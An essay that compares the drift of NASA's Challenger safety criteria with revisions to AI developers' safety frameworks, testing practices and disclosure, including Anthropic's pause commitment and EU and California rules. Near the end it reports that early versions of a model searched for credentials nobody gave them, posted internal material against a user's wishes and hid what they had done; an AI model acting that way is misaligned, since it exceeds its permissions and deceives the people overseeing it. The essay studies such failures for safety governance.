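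Renewing an exception can become a formality, as it did with Mulloy's launch constraint. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the constraint required him to show whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Worse damage enlarged that base, so the check became easier to pass. A Commission member suggested that the amount of damage accepted for flight had risen with experience, and Mulloy agreed that it had for the ring that never sealed. An exception should therefore expire unless someone produces new evidence beyond another release without visible harm.

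Writing down in advance what would prove the safety argument wrong also helps. Under the EU Code, a developer's report on each model must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for releasing it would no longer hold. The hypothetical developer accepted log-switching because a separate monitor caught every case. If it had written "this exception ends if the monitor misses one", the exception would have ended with the fourth model, when the monitor missed two cases.

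A fixed baseline can still change. Tests stop being useful once every model scores near the top, and a limit may turn out to be stricter than the danger requires. The following procedure lets a developer loosen a limit without making it easy to do so for the sake of one release:

1. Apply the looser limit only to models whose results nobody has seen yet. A stricter limit can take effect at once.
2. Run the old test and the new one on the same earlier model, so that a change in the test does not look like a change in the danger.
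3. Have someone with no stake in the release check the evidence.
4. Keep the old limit on the review charts for the next several releases, with the date of the change and the reason for it.

A drawback of the first step is that a developer with good evidence may have to hold back a safe model. In an urgent case, it can use an exception instead, which leaves the baseline unchanged. The EU Code is weaker on this point. A developer that updates its framework must give a version number and date, explain how and why the framework changed, and show the new version to the EU's AI Office. But the provision on updates does not prohibit the developer from raising a limit after seeing a new model's results.

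Feynman thought the schedule was the underlying problem. Engineers often could not work fast enough to meet criteria that had started out conservative, so the criteria changed, "often with apparently logical arguments", in time for the next flight. He found one exception in the Shuttle programme, the flight software. A separate group tested it as a critical customer would and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. This had happened only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman replied that NASA should save money by asking for fewer changes to the software.

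### What a record without disaster proves

Feynman wrote that reviewers often accepted a risk because the Shuttle had flown with the same risk before. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. We can work out how much comfort a safe record does provide.

Suppose each flight has the same chance p of disaster, and one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The chance that n flights all end safely is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

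p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95 percent upper limit on the risk per flight is the value above which a clean record of n flights would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Unless n is small, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Comparable trials without a failure | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
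| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, so its safe record could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a nearly 12 percent risk of disaster per flight. Another safe flight would have lowered that upper bound only from 11.7 to 11.3 percent.

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far smaller. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could not settle the matter, since even at 1 in 100 there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 flights would succeed. To support the managers' figure by flying alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights. (The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and was lost twice, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.)

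NASA had better evidence of the Shuttle's risk than the absence of disaster. Its range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design. He also pointed out that if the risk was not tiny, flights should show problems and near failures well before a disaster, as the Shuttle's had.

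A run of safe AI releases is weaker evidence about the next one than a run of safe Shuttle flights. Ten releases without a disaster would leave an upper limit of 26 percent on the chance of disaster per release even if each had carried the same risk, but the risk changes from one release to the next. A new model can usually do things that the last one could not, and customers give it more tools and harder work. If an older model was too weak to help anyone make a weapon, its clean record provides almost no evidence about a model that is strong enough to. Some harms also take months to come to light, so a recent release may only seem harmless.

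A developer may have data from millions of conversations rather than just ten releases, which is enough to measure common harms but not to rule out rare ones. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a million conversations will contain about 100 examples, and the developer can measure whether a new model does better. If three million comparable conversations contain no case of some harm, the rate is probably below one in a million, but at a billion conversations a year that would still allow up to 1,000 cases annually.

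For rare catastrophes, most of those conversations are not relevant trials. Imagine that 10 million conversations include 30 in which a skilled person seriously tries to get help with an attack on a power grid, and that all 30 attempts fail. The number of trials in the formula should then be 30, which gives an upper limit of 9.5 percent on the chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer probably does not know that the number is 30. The attempts are also not independent, since one person who finds a way around the safeguards can tell others. The developer would learn more by paying experts to make several hundred serious attempts before release than by counting another million ordinary conversations.

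### The O-ring data with the undamaged flights put back

NASA and Thiokol could have learned more from their 24 flights by studying damage to the seals instead of waiting for a seal to fail. Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, studied that damage in a 1989 article, and Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger*. On the night before the Challenger launch, people at NASA and Thiokol had looked at the seven flights with damage to field-joint O-rings and concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Plotted against temperature, the damage on these seven flights forms a rough U, with more at the cold and warm ends than in the middle.

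They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights with data (one flight's boosters were lost at sea). All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have included the four coldest only about once in 250 times. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

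The misleading U also depended heavily on one launch, Flight 61-A, which was the warmest of the seven and had two damaged rings. Cherry suggests that if only one ring had been damaged on that flight, people might have reached the right answer even from the incomplete chart.

Dalal and his colleagues fitted a curve relating temperature to the probability of damage and estimated how often damage would lead to a failed joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The risk for the flight can be high even when the risk for each joint is low. Glydon shows that if each of the six joints has a 97.7 percent chance of working, the chance that all six work is 0.977^6, or about 87 percent.

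The 13 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, because the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and argues that the kind of curve used in earlier analyses is poorly suited to predictions so far outside the data.

A similar calculation in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, which the committee offered only as an illustration, shows how the uncertainty builds up. It breaks the failure of a joint at 31°F into four steps:

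1. Hot gas erodes the primary ring. The committee's estimate was 95 percent, but its 90 percent interval ran from 50 to 100 percent.
2. Gas also leaks past the eroded ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases, or 29 percent.
3. The leak erodes the secondary ring, as it had in 2 of 7 cases, again 29 percent.
4. The secondary ring fails. This had never happened in flight, so the committee left the figure open.

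If an eroded secondary O-ring failed one time in four, the 90 percent interval for the probability of a field-joint failure somewhere on the Shuttle ran from 1 to nearly 12 percent. Nobody could have given NASA a precise risk that night, but even the low end of that range was a thousand times the managers' estimate for the whole vehicle.

Dalal and his colleagues thought the key question was what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. People are more likely to answer that fairly before a particular launch depends on it. The reviewers of 1985 had used experience to excuse any damage that fell within it. Some participants that night instead used experience to set a limit, proposing to wait until the temperature rose above 53°F, the coldest they had flown in, because they had no data below that. Similarly, an AI developer that has tested a model only on tasks lasting up to eight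 hours could stop customers from leaving it to run unsupervised for a week.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

Comparing a model with an earlier one is sometimes sensible. If a developer has thoroughly tested a large model and later releases a smaller, cheaper version, repeating every test could be a waste. The EU Code provides for this in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. The appendix calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model".

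A model can serve as the reference for a given danger only if it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it, or if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. In either case, the developer must also know the model's design and safeguards well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

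The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must score no higher than the reference on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard "minor increases" in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but its safety margin must be wide enough to cover measurement errors.

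If a model qualifies for a particular danger, the developer does not need independent outsiders to test it for that danger. If it qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

The condition on test scores prevents most drift, because a new flagship model that scores well above its predecessor cannot qualify. But a chain of minor increases could still add up. Suppose the reference model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer treats a rise of two percentage points as minor. If the developer may compare each new model with the one before, the fifth can reach 50 percent without any outside test. Under a rule that all five be compared with the original, the developer would have to defend a ten-point rise as minor, which would be much harder.

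The appendix does not expressly forbid the chain. The best protection against it is the requirement that a reference model has completed the full assessment. A developer could argue that a model that used the exemptions did complete every part that applied to it. But under the appendix, if a reference model loses its status and the developer does not find another within six months, the developer must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This wording implies that a model that skipped those parts has not completed the assessment and so cannot be a reference itself. The stricter reading is therefore more natural, but the AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that a model that relied on an exemption may not serve as a reference.

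Other gaps would remain. A model from before July 2025 can be a reference without ever having gone through the full assessment, although few new frontier models will score as low as one that old. Companies release several models a year, so a developer given six months may replace a model before the missing tests are due. The full assessment also uses limits that the developer wrote and can revise, so a company could follow the comparison rule perfectly and still drift by raising those limits.

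### OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits designed to change over time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to share limits on AI development, measured by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

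A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would require safeguards before each increase in ability.

A limit can rise on stated conditions without drifting, as long as the standard for adequate safeguards stays fixed. If companies write down which tests the safeguards must pass at each step before anyone reaches it, each step has its own baseline. If they wait until a model is ready, the easiest argument will be that the safeguards held at the last step and nothing went wrong. Small steps would not solve this, because ten successive 5 percent reductions in perplexity lower it by about 40 percent in total.

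Perplexity would be a weak measure on its own, because predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at a task. A company could use this training to make a model much better at breaking into computer networks while its perplexity on the agreed chart stayed the same. Companies could still require safeguards before each step by keeping perplexity as one trigger and adding direct tests of dangerous abilities. The stricter safeguards would apply as soon as a model reached either limit.

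## How developers' safety frameworks have changed

A developer's safety framework is the obvious place to look for its baseline, but the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, which researches AI governance, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar documents.

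A reader can use these revisions as evidence by recording, for each change, the old text, the new text, the stated reason, the date, and the nearest release, incident or competitive event. Comparing the company's announcement with the document itself also helps, because a summary can omit the most important change. A redline, which marks every word added or deleted, makes this easier. Anthropic offers redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

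| Framework and date | Old text | New text | Stated reason | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | Repeat full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Six months | The shorter interval rushed the testers | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
| Google DeepMind 2, 4 Feb 2025 | No condition about other companies | Adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them | Some safeguards do little good unless everyone uses them | Wider release of Gemini 2.0, 1 day later |
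| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | First use of stricter safeguards, under 2 months later |
| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | No condition about other companies | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A rival's release can change the overall risk | o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later |
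| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security must stop most sophisticated insiders | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats do not depend on theft by a few employees | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No general promise to pause alone | A lone pause could put less careful companies in front | Report on Claude Opus 4.6, 14 days earlier |
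| Anthropic 3.4, 8 Jul 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company | Risk report, the following month |

### Anthropic's first four versions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, dealt mainly with people of modest skill and resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

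Version 2.0 followed 13 months later. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the first version. Its latest tests had finished three days late, for instance, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests could not establish the required safety buffer, the gap between the tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic judged all four lapses to pose minimal risk. The new version doubled the testing interval and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

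This is fairly close to Vaughan's cycle. Anthropic found departures from its standard, recorded them, judged them harmless and then loosened the standard. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company disclosed all four lapses. The removal of the buffer requirement is more worrying. Anthropic dropped it on the grounds that nobody could measure the buffer reliably, which could equally have been a reason for more caution. But version 2.0 also tightened some rules, adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and requiring written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

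Anthropic's policy page lists a new commitment in version 2.1 to reconsider all its thresholds whenever the company moves to stricter safeguards. But the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that this replaced an older promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited a promise of this kind to a critic as evidence that the policy was clear about when the company would pause. Anthropic dropped the promise less than two months before it first used ASL-3 safeguards, which is when the promise would have come due.

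### The security change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 included a security standard to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The standard originally made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic still had to guard against a skilled employee acting alone. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic announced the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied ASL-3 to.

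The company argued that the weapons threat came from many people using a model without safeguards. This was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, the danger was sabotage by the model itself.

This addresses the purpose of the old standard, as a justified revision should. But the changelog cites no new evidence, and the argument about numbers has a gap, because a single employee who posted the weights online could give everyone a model without safeguards.

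Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against sophisticated technical employees with authorized access, which he considers "an unrealistic goal" in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the less demanding interpretation even without some of the controls it had built.

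Feasibility was therefore probably one reason for the change, although the company discusses only the threat in its changelog. The threat analysis could still be right, but a company that narrows a requirement eight days before a release that depends on the change should expect outsiders to suspect that it changed the requirement to allow the release. The company could have addressed that suspicion by publishing the analysis months earlier or by releasing the model under a recorded exception.

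### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0 moved security strong enough to resist hackers working for a major state to the industry recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone, and dropped the general commitment to pause.

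In exchange, the company took on new duties:

- A **risk report** every three to six months covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must both approve the report.
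- A **Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals, which are not binding. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.
- **External review** of a risk report becomes compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with what had been the higher of two levels, a model that could compress two years of AI progress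 into one.

Anthropic's announcement did not discuss that change, but the company had already written a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, even though it thought the old rule did not require one. Williams and Freund note that nuclear and radiological risks also disappeared from the policy without explanation.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

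Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

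Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, presents it mainly as correcting a design mistake. The old policy, he argues, put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced the company to stop. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think staff made unreasonable decisions. He also thinks safety goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. ASL-3's protections against jailbreaks were such a goal, and many teams worked to meet it. The requirements expected for ASL-4, however, seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope.

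His account of the pressure is believable and resembles what Feynman found in the Shuttle's engine programme, where schedule pressure weakened strict criteria. But that doesn't mean the limit had to be removed. If a burdensome limit distorts the measurements, another remedy is to assign the measuring to people who don't bear the burden.

Karnofsky considered two alternatives to revising the policy. Anthropic could have waited until the last moment, but he thought that would look worse than a reasoned revision, and the old rules were already interfering with daily work. It could also have invoked an escape clause in the old policy that applied if rivals were careless. He expected that this would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn that such promises lapse as soon as they are inconvenient.

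### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably after studying it closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard, and they value the risk reports because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

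However, they think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Reporting a high risk would cause less alarm than halting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

Mowshowitz is harsher. He thanks Anthropic for being open but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some people used those assurances to decide whether to work for the company or support it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding.

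The two sides disagree more about Anthropic's original promise than about its decision to abandon it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody wants the company to pause purely because it once said it would. He concludes that the policy now contains "only statements of intent", and has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost.

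### Four more revisions in under five months

Anthropic took 29 months to get from version 1.0 of its safety framework to version 3.0. It then issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

Some of these revisions tightened the rules. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers.

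In version 3.3, Anthropic made its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. The earlier threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one is stricter because it covers weapons whose effects could only equal those of COVID-19, but looser because the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic announced only that the threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers had to compare the two texts to see these changes. The new definition also uses what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, which is useful because that baseline does not shift each time a company releases a stronger model.

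The threshold for automated AI research changed twice more. Version 3.1 specified that AI must double the rate of progress in overall AI abilities, not just researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if the normal rate is a ninefold gain per year, doubling it would produce two years of gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI's help but AI tools keep it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate, since 9 is 3 × 3. The overall pace is unchanged, however, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. But if the other causes of the slowdown then went away, progress could jump to 81-fold a year. The threshold also counts acceleration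 that Anthropic expects, so it would give advance warning of the jump only if the company had predicted it.

The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each clarification may be sensible, but these two both resolved an ambiguity in favour of the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. The current text also has a separate trigger, a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. This is a much higher bar than the 2025 threshold, which referred to an entry-level researcher. The definition also determines which models count as "highly capable" and therefore when external review becomes compulsory. Vaughan's account would lead an investigator to look first at a series of small, reasonable adjustments to a definition.

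Version 3.4 also reduced to 200 the number of employees entitled to read the full risk reports. Version 3.0 had relied on those readers to object if the public reports left out too much. Two hundred people are still a large group, but whether they would object may depend on who they are, and the policy lets the company choose them.

The new arrangements have produced some results. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic had also set a roadmap goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

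### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic postponed the public release of a model and limited its own employees' use of it, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the classifiers, programs that detect and block misuse, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

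The six-week delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would release models regardless of their safeguards. It may not be long enough to prove Mowshowitz wrong, although Amodei called such delays costly. It also shows that a company can pause without a rule that forces it to. However, Amodei did not say what figure the classifiers must reach, at least in the remarks CyberScoop quotes, so outsiders could not tell in January whether the safeguards had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

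The delay did not restore the old policy either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to slow it down instead.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and clauses about rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower.

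The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels. OpenAI could now release a model with a high level of dangerous ability if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and planned to handle it through other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's list of changes didn't mention that it no longer required tests on versions of a model fine-tuned (given extra training) for misuse. The omission resembles the one in Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 of its own framework two weeks earlier.

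OpenAI's new framework did have some effect. In July 2025 the company applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The clause about rivals drew the most attention. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep them more protective than the rival's.

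Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it tightened the framework by recommending a level of security for each dangerous ability and adding a section on models that might deceive their developers. It also made its promises more conditional, warning that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally.

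Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's safety framework changed in its response to rivals. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 required only that a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under these earlier versions, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to delay a "highly capable" model for stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release to do so.

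Such clauses are reasonable where attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but the least careful company may end up setting everyone's standard. If one developer's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a new rival's block 60 percent, a clause that required only better protection than the rival's would let the developer drop to 61 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and an outside body should do that instead.

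### Do the changes follow evidence or competition?

Several loosened rules took effect within days of a new model, but timing alone does not show whether the companies were learning from experience or gradually accepting lower standards. No single competitive event seems to explain version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky had sought it for a year, and the company justified it partly by a situation that had not yet arisen.

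Anthropic responded differently to uncertainty about its models' capabilities in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was too weak to help make weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards under its existing rule as a precaution. In February 2026, when it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, it instead replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The sabotage report reduces this contrast but does not remove it.

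Version 3.0 as a whole is better described as a deliberate choice, made partly because of competition and partly because of experience with the old rules, than as the kind of drift Vaughan described. NASA's managers took small steps and thought they were following their rules, whereas Anthropic's leaders knew they were withdrawing a major promise, explained why, and published the new text, opening it to criticism. The company had considered defining the higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected the idea because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That option would have been much closer to what happened with the O-rings. The narrower revisions, such as the insider footnote and the changing definition of automated research, are more plausible examples of drift.

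An open reversal can still make later drift harder to see. Once a company no longer states in its policy when it will stop, critics cannot point to a broken limit. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are probably the best remaining baseline, since the company must discuss in its risk reports whether it meets them. Anthropic expects to revise the recommendations too, so readers will need to keep the February 2026 list to compare later reports with it.

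### What California requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary practice into law. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company does not follow its own framework.

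The law therefore gives investigators a dated text and a stated reason, but it does not stop a company from loosening its standards. A developer could still raise a limit, release a model the next day and explain the new limit four weeks later.

Anthropic meets its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The company states in the Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy is not meant to cover every legal obligation. A change to that policy may therefore not trigger the legal duty to publish a justification, although Anthropic has promised to log such changes anyway. Anyone tracking the company's standards should keep dated copies of both documents.

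## How testing and reporting before release have changed

A company can lower its standards without changing its safety framework by testing for less time, publishing less or accepting weaker evidence. Four measures help detect this: how long the company tested each model, whether it published the system card at launch, what evidence it used to rule out dangerous abilities, and which anomalies recur from one card to the next. The table shows the first two for eight releases. A dash marks missing data.

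| Release | Known testing time | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Six months | At launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | – | About three weeks late |
| GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | – | None |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | – | At launch |
| Grok 4, Jul 2025 | – | About six weeks late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb 2026 | – | At launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 24 hours before internal use, then six weeks before a limited release | At launch |
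| Gemini 4 Argon, announced Sep 2026 | – | 13 days after the announcement |

The record is too thin to show a trend in testing time, because developers rarely publish it and the two figures in the table measure different things. The record is also selective, because a company that studies its models closely and publishes the results will seem to have more anomalies than one that does neither. Newer methods also find problems that older ones would have missed. Staff who resign over safety or tell journalists about rushed tests may not be typical.

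### Shorter tests and late system cards

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes one of the testers, says that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with later models.

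OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework.

Automation could explain part of the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit in which one AI model probed the new model in 2,300 sessions and another scored the results. But some dangers take a long time to appear however fast the tests run, as happened with Mythos Preview.

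Anthropic previously let employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it first added a 24-hour review with about a dozen sets of checks. The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and employees began using it widely on 24 February 2026. The worst behaviour emerged only later. Early versions searched for credentials nobody had given them, posted internal material publicly against a user's wishes and, in a few cases, hid what they had done.

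Anthropic estimated that the model attempted concealment in less than 0.001 percent of interactions. At that rate, testers would need at least 300,000 comparable interactions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one attempt. The review procedure was stricter than before, but its results were falsely reassuring. The company later concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks, and that the short window had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. It plans to keep the review and make the tests more realistic.

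Published policies give little guidance on how long testing should last. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found that nine of 12 developers had policies covering when or how often to test. A company could keep a promise to test before release by testing for a single day.

Missing documents are easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's term for a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and regarded that version as experimental. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after the model's release.

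Labels such as "experimental" can exempt a release from a rule without anyone changing the rule, much as NASA counted no engine failures because it had decided that a cracked blade was not a failure. The missing model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mattered because the model had reached the company's early-warning threshold for cybersecurity, according to a later report in The Decoder.

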